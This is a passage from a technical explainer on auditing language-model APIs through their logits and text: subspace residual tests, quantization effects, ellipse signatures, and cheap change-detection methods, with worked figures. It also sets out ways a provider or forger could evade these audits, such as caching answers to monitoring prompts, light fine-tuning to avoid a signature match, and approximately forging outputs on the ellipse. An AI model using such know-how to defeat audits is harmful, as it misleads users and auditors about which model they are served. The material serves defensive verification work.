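Cancelling units can also be added to the feed-forward layers of a real transformer without changing its outputs, so in exact arithmetic, logits alone can never determine a network's exact inner width or number of parameters. They could at most establish the minimum size a network needs to produce those outputs. Training is unlikely to produce units that cancel exactly, so an estimate based on typical designs can still be useful, but it relies on an assumption about the developer's choices.

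The figure of 87.5 per cent does not carry over to real language models, because it follows from the choice of 8 content dimensions in a toy network 64 wide. Real hidden states vary in many more directions, since the measured ranks of LLaMA and Pythia match their full widths almost exactly. These measurements also make it unlikely that an ordinary language model's measured width would fall far below its true width, as the toy network's does.

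Intrinsic dimension would also be harder to measure in a real model. The method needs many outputs that lie close together, which Khilar could get from the toy network by varying the 8 numbers as finely as necessary. A user of a language model can only change whole tokens, which may move the hidden state a long way. Rounding and nondeterminism would add false directions to small neighbourhoods, where the true differences between outputs are smallest. Nobody appears to have tried the measurement on the logits of a commercial model.

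Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the output layer, which they attributed to the network's nonlinearity. Khilar argues that the real obstacle is the large number of parameters that can't be detected from the output. That can't be the whole explanation, because earlier attacks recovered small networks with ReLU units, a simpler kind of nonlinearity, closely enough to reproduce their behaviour, even though such networks can also contain units that cancel each other out. An attacker doesn't need the original parameters if a different set gives the same outputs.

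Those attacks rely on conditions that language models do not meet. They make tiny changes to a network's numerical inputs and observe precise outputs, but a language model accepts only tokens. According to Carlini and colleagues, language models also differ from those networks in their size, attention layers and limited output precision. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit can be proved for realistic architectures.

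## Can the output subspace identify a model or reveal an update?

Two models with the same hidden size usually have different output subspaces, because the subspace depends on the entries of the output matrix as well as its width. Finlayson and colleagues proposed using the subspace as a signature. An output in a model's subspace probably came from that model or another with the same output matrix. The signature easily separates unrelated models, even after coarse rounding. It is less reliable for detecting updates, because the subspace can stay the same when a provider retrains most of the model, and the provider can also change it without any training.

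### The residual test

The residual test measures how much of an output vector lies outside a candidate model's output subspace. The analyst gets the subspace from the candidate's published output matrix or from a collection of its outputs, then finds the point in it that is closest to the output under test. If z is the centred output and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, then

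relative residual = ‖z − UUᵀz‖ / ‖z‖

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The result is 0 for an output inside the subspace and 1 for an output perpendicular to it.

In the three-token toy model with output matrix (3, 2, 1), every centred output is a multiple of (1, 0, −1), so its residual is 0. A second model with output matrix (3, 1, 2) produces multiples of (1, −1, 0). The closest point to (1, −1, 0) in the first model's subspace is (0.5, 0, −0.5). This leaves a residual of (0.5, −1, 0.5), which is 87 per cent as long as the original vector, so the output did not come from the first model.

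The test needs scores for more than h tokens. With h or fewer, some hidden state can nearly always reproduce the scores exactly, so every candidate fits. The 20 log-probabilities in a single API response are therefore too few. The scores must also refer to the same tokens in both models, which complicates comparisons between models with different vocabularies.

Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on Pythia-70m, a small open model whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They took an output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and computed its residual against several Pythia checkpoints and models. The output fitted the subspace of the checkpoint that produced it, but not that of the checkpoint before or after it, or of any similar model they tested. The analyst doesn't need to know the prompt, because a model's subspace contains its outputs for all prompts.

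The researchers explain this by noting that two different h-dimensional subspaces intersect in a smaller space. Two unrelated 512-dimensional subspaces in Pythia-70m's 50,304-dimensional output space would normally share only the zero vector. Neighbouring checkpoints are closely related, however, so their subspaces may differ by only a small angle. Whether the test can separate them depends on how large that angle is relative to the error in the data. The published experiment used one output from a small model that the researchers could run themselves, so it provides little evidence about how the test would perform on coarser data from a commercial service.

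### The noise floor of the test

Rounding leaves a residual even when the candidate is the right model. If the rounding errors are independent with standard deviation s, the residual is about s√(l − h), where l is the number of tokens and h is the hidden size. In the worked example, with 100,000 tokens, a hidden size of 4,096 and logits with a standard deviation of 2, a typical output has a length of 2√100,000, or about 632. The table gives the residual from rounding logits between 16 and 32.

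| Output format | Typical error s | Residual | Share of the output's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.0000006 | 0.0002 | 0.00003% |
| float16 | 0.0045 | 1.4 | 0.22% |
| bfloat16 | 0.036 | 11 | 1.8% |

An unrelated random subspace contains only h/l, or about 4 per cent, of the output's squared length. The residual is then √0.96, or 98 per cent, of the output's length, which is more than fifty times the bfloat16 floor.

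Real models are not random, and two models trained on similar text probably both give common words high scores. If half of the output's squared length lay in directions the two models share, the residual would still be about 69 per cent. An analyst can find a realistic figure by running the test on several known models with the same vocabulary.

Estimating the candidate's subspace from its own rounded outputs adds another error. If the hidden states vary randomly and n outputs went into the estimate, the residual of a new output grows by a factor of about

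√(n / (n − h))

The floor rises from 1.8 per cent to 4.0 per cent with 5,096 outputs, 2.5 per cent with 8,192 and 1.9 per cent with 40,960. This calculation assumes that the analyst keeps only the first h singular directions and that all of them are above the noise.

Nondeterminism does not raise the residual of logit vectors that come from a single pass. For vectors assembled from several calls, variation of 0.02 per logit between calls raises the bfloat16 residual floor only from 1.8 to about 2.0 per cent.

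### Reading changes in the logits and the subspace

Finlayson and colleagues also suggest monitoring a service by checking whether its logits and its subspace have changed. The first two columns below give their interpretations, and the third lists other explanations.

| Observation | Proposed interpretation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes | No update | An update that affects only other prompts, or stored answers to the test prompts |
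| Only the logits change | Changed hidden prompt or partial fine-tune | Nondeterminism, new hardware or quantization of earlier layers |
| The subspace undergoes a low-rank change | LoRA update | A few retrained tokens or corrupted outputs |
| The subspace changes more broadly | Full fine-tune | A requantized output matrix, a different model or a relabelled vocabulary |

If a provider can recognize the test, unchanged answers are weak evidence that the model has not changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to monitor services and points out that a provider could evade it by storing its answers to the monitoring prompts. A provider might also send different kinds of request to different versions of a model.

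A change in the logits is even harder to interpret, because nondeterminism alone can make two readings of the same model differ. The analyst needs repeated readings from before and after the suspected change to check whether the difference exceeds the usual variation.

A stable subspace does not show that an update was small. If a provider freezes the output matrix during fine-tuning, the subspace stays exactly the same even if every other parameter changes. In a model with 8 billion parameters and an output matrix of 410 million, about 95 per cent of the parameters can change this way. Retraining the scale or bias in the final normalization also preserves the subspace, because both act before the output matrix.

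A subspace can change for a trivial reason. Chauvin and colleagues recorded one service whose returned tokens suddenly changed while the probabilities stayed the same, and they suspect a superficial change to the tokenizer. If the scores had moved to different tokens throughout the vocabulary, a residual test that matched scores by token would have detected a new subspace even though the network was unchanged.

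A large residual also doesn't prove that two models are unrelated. Finlayson and colleagues warn that someone misusing an open model could fine-tune it slightly to avoid a match. A match is stronger evidence, but it identifies only the output matrix, which several fine-tuned versions of a model may share.

### How far quantization tilts the subspace

Requantizing the output matrix keeps its width, and so the limit on the rank, but changes the subspace. Suppose that W becomes W + D, where D contains rounding errors. The output for a hidden state g is then

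(W + D)g = Wg + Dg

The first part lies in the old subspace, so only Dg can contribute to the residual. Let ρ be the typical size of the weight errors divided by the typical size of the weights. If the errors are independent of the weights and the hidden states, Dg is about ρ times as long as Wg. The old subspace contains only about 4 per cent of Dg's squared length, so the relative residual is roughly

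ρ√(1 − h/l) ≈ 0.98ρ

A relative weight error of 1.8 per cent therefore tilts the subspace about as much as the floor from bfloat16 outputs.

The next table applies this to three ways of storing a float32 output matrix with normally distributed weights. The 8-bit version uses one scale per row, and the 4-bit version uses one per block of 64 weights. The largest weight in each row or block sets its scale.

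| Stored format | Relative weight error | Residual from the tilt alone | Residual with bfloat16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 1.8% |
| 8-bit integers | 0.86% | 0.85% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit integers | 10.7% | 10.5% | 10.6% |

A switch to 4-bit weights is easy to detect. The 8-bit tilt is half the size of the floor, but an analyst might still detect it. With nearly 100,000 tokens, independent rounding errors give almost the same residual each time, so a rise from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent on the same prompts would be significant. With float32 outputs, the 8-bit tilt is about 30,000 times the floor.

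The estimate will be wrong for models whose hidden states align with the strongest directions of the output matrix. Their logit vectors are longer than they would be under random alignment, so the same weight errors cause a smaller relative residual.

A small training run can tilt the subspace less than quantization does. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3 8B for 42 steps with a learning rate of 0.000001. Their optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. The output weights in the worked example have a standard deviation of 1/32, so 42 steps would change them by at most about 0.13 per cent of that. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits would tilt the subspace at least six times as far. The size of a tilt therefore cannot show whether the provider trained the model or changed how it runs.

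For an open model, the analyst can test the quantization explanation by quantizing the published output matrix in each common format and computing the residual against each version. If one version brings the residual down to the floor, quantization explains the change. The analyst can't run this test on a closed model because the original matrix isn't available.

This problem arises only if the provider quantizes the output matrix. In their 2025 paper on signatures, Finlayson and colleagues say, without testing it, that providers generally leave this matrix at higher precision. If they are right, most quantization changes the logits but not their subspace, so it would look like a partial fine-tune or a new hidden prompt.

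### Detecting a low-rank update

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters by keeping a weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices to it. If a developer applies it to the output matrix, W becomes W + AB, where A has r columns, B has r rows, and r is often small, such as 8.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest looking for such an update by collecting outputs L before it and L′ after it, then seeking a decomposition

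L = WH and L′ = (W + AB)H′

They left an efficient algorithm to future work and did not carry out the test.

Counting dimensions would be simpler. The new outputs are combinations of the columns of W and the r columns of A, so the old and new outputs together span at most h + r dimensions. With a hidden size of 4,096 and r = 8, the limit is 4,104, whereas a change to the whole matrix could raise the joint rank to 8,192. The analyst needs more than 4,104 outputs in total to distinguish the two cases, and preferably several thousand from each period.

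A change is much easier to detect when it is concentrated in a few directions. Suppose the old subspace is known exactly, and the update adds 0.1 per cent to the outputs in the worked example. If this change lies in eight equally strong directions, each has a singular value of about 20 across 8,192 prompts, just above the bfloat16 noise floor of 14.7. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each singular value is only about 0.9, which is far too small to detect.

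Even so, this test would miss many LoRA updates, because developers often apply LoRA only to layers before the output layer. For example, the LoRA variants that Chauvin and colleagues made for their benchmark change only the attention layers. The output layer's matrix stays fixed, so no analysis of the subspace can detect these variants.

Other changes would look like a LoRA update. If a developer retrains only the output matrix rows for eight special tokens, the matrix changes by a matrix of rank at most 8. Eight corrupted outputs can also add eight dimensions. An analyst can rule out corruption by repeating the measurement with new prompts, and can spot retrained tokens because only their scores change.

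### The ellipse within the subspace

The final normalization restricts outputs further. RMSNorm rescales every hidden state to nearly the same length, so the normalized states lie close to a sphere in h dimensions. The learned scale and the output matrix stretch and rotate this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, and any learned bias shifts it. LayerNorm also leads to an ellipse, but with one dimension fewer.

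This example uses a model with a three-token vocabulary and a hidden size of 2, and ignores centring for simplicity. The model's normalized hidden states have length 1 and its output matrix has rows (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so its outputs lie on an ellipse that extends 3 units from the origin along one axis and 1 along the other. The vector (3, 1, 0) lies in the output subspace, but only the hidden state (1, 1) could produce it. That state has a length of 1.41, so this model cannot have produced the vector.

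Finlayson and colleagues turn this into a test. They undo the output matrix, bias and scale, then measure how far the length of the resulting hidden state is from 1. They generated outputs with the open models Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss, and with the second-to-last checkpoint of Olmo 2. They used the tokens that all the models share to move each output into every other model's subspace, so that the linear test could no longer separate them. The true source always gave the smallest distance from 1, by several orders of magnitude, and the two Olmo checkpoints were clearly distinct.

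The main advantage of the ellipse is that it is harder to forge. After collecting about h independent outputs, anyone can combine them into new vectors that lie in the same subspace. To place new vectors exactly on the ellipse, a forger would apparently have to work out its shape, which takes about h(h + 3)/2 outputs for a model with RMSNorm. For a hidden size of 4,096, that is 8.4 million instead of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of collecting the outputs at September 2025 prices:

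| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Fitting the ellipse is another obstacle, because the running time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. Doubling the hidden size multiplies the time by 64. The researchers timed a fitting algorithm on 64 processors for hidden sizes from 8 to 256. They extrapolated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, but warn that this is only a rough guide. They did recover the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64, though its stretches came out slightly too small because of the correction in the normalization formula.

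They propose that a provider could share its ellipse with a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether the provider's model produced a given output. They know of no way to forge an output without fitting the ellipse, but do not claim to have proved that none exists.

### How precise the ellipse test must be

An approximate forgery looks much easier than an exact one. The following is a derivation, and nobody appears to have tested it. Take three genuine centred outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃ and combine them as

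⅔z₁ + ⅔z₂ − ⅓z₃

The coefficients add up to 1, so the bias stays correct. Their squares also add up to 1, so the combined hidden state has exactly the right length if the angle between the normalized hidden states is the same for all three pairs. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the angles differ slightly, and the length is typically wrong by about 0.9 per cent. A verifier who accepts errors of 1 per cent would accept most such forgeries.

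Whether a verifier can be stricter depends on the singular values of the output matrix. If they are equal, bfloat16 rounding errors mostly average out, and the measured length is off by only about 0.01 per cent. If they fall off as 1/i, inverting the matrix magnifies errors in the directions with small singular values, and genuine outputs appear about 1.5 per cent too long. A stricter test would then need more precise logits or a correction for the expected noise.

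Noise also reduces the accuracy of an ellipse recovered from outputs. Khilar's noise experiment, described earlier, used the ellipse to recover the toy model's output matrix, with a typical error of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ when the logits were exact.

Batch-dependent nondeterminism cannot move a single-pass vector off the ellipse, because the server normalizes the hidden state in every run. Averaging repeated outputs moves the result slightly inside the ellipse, because the average of several points on a sphere lies inside it. If outputs change by 1 per cent between calls, averaging reduces the length by only about 0.005 per cent. A fixed temperature other than 1 has a larger effect because it rescales the whole ellipse.

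The ellipse is a poor detector of requantization because projecting an output back into the old subspace discards most of the change. In the evenly used example, even 4-bit weights would alter the measured length by less than 0.1 per cent, while the ordinary residual would be over 10 per cent.

### Comparing text samples

Several tests avoid the subspace and compare a service's behaviour statistically. Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs only text. The analyst samples completions of the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The test then measures how often two completions have the same token at the same position:

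distance = agreement within the reference + agreement within the service − 2 × agreement between them

If both sources follow the same distribution, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, the analyst repeatedly draws two samples from the reference, or shuffles the two sets of completions together and splits them again, and recomputes the distance each time.

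In simulations with 25 prompts, ten completions per prompt and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it missed a typical alteration in about a quarter of trials. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit inference. It also detected the Llama-3 8B fine-tune described above more than half the time after 42 steps, when the output subspace would have tilted by less than a tenth of the bfloat16 floor.

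Random sampling varies the text far more than nondeterminism does, so the test needs no special correction for nondeterminism. In their audit of commercial services, Gao and colleagues accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as legitimate and flagged a service only if it differed from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level but lowers the test's statistical power.

The audit covered 31 endpoints (each a particular model on a particular service) across nine providers of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, fewer than one would be expected by chance. The cause is less certain. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its completions also seemed less varied. A lower sampling temperature, which changes neither the weights nor the output subspace, could explain that.

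*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It combined the test with LLMmap, which matches a service's answers to those of known models. On three providers, the two methods broadly agreed. For example, both found discrepancies in one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test compares only the sampled answers.

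### Tracking log-probabilities

Log-probabilities contain more information than text, and Chauvin and colleagues use them to make monitoring much cheaper. Their method sends the one-letter prompt "x" and asks for one token and its top log-probabilities. It treats nondeterminism as ordinary sampling noise. The analyst repeats the request in two periods, averages each token's log-probability within each period, and computes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Shuffling the readings between the periods shows how large a difference chance would produce.

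The researchers created 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or removing weights. They mixed their test requests with other traffic to produce realistic variation. The table compares their method with two others. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

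| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The difference in cost is clear, but the intervals for the first two methods overlap, so their overall accuracy may be similar. Log-probability tracking did best on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of one in every 1,024 weights, while Model Equality Testing reliably detected removal only when half of the weights were gone. All three methods had difficulty detecting small LoRA updates.

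Over more than four months, hourly checks of 189 endpoints produced 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers required a difference at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average and compared one full day of readings with the next, which also helps to cancel daily cycles in server load. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.

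### Using near-ties between tokens

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect model changes without log-probabilities. They look for prompts, which they call border inputs, on which two tokens are almost tied for most likely. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and make one of the tokens disappear from the answers.

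With exact real numbers, a perfect tie would almost never occur. The researchers attribute the many ties they found to rounding and nondeterminism, which make rank harder to measure but make this test possible. The test would probably fail at temperature zero on a server with batch-invariant kernels, because the server would break every tie the same way each time.

The B3IT method finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. A later check samples five of these prompts three times each and compares the token frequencies with the reference.

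Three samples of one prompt would not be enough, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three samples show the same token a quarter of the time even when the model has not changed. With five independent prompts, the chance of this happening on all five is about 0.1 per cent. The reference is much less likely to cause a missed change, because its 50 samples almost always include both tokens.

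On nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at an estimated $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.88 for $67. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning. These figures are not directly comparable with those for log-probability tracking, because the later study used different models and a wider range of changes.

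Different searches found border inputs on between 73 and 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate test, daily checks of 53 endpoints found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One matched a public announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The other seven had no direct confirmation.

An analyst could also use these tests to decide when a residual test is worth the expense. Assembling a vector from only 5,000 of the 100,000 tokens takes 1,250 calls instead of 25,000. An unrelated subspace would leave a residual of about 43 per cent, still far above the bfloat16 floor of 0.8 per cent for this shorter vector. If the analyst had recorded the subspace before the alarm, a residual at the floor would point to a change before the output matrix, while a larger one would point to a change in the matrix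 itself or an error in the collection.
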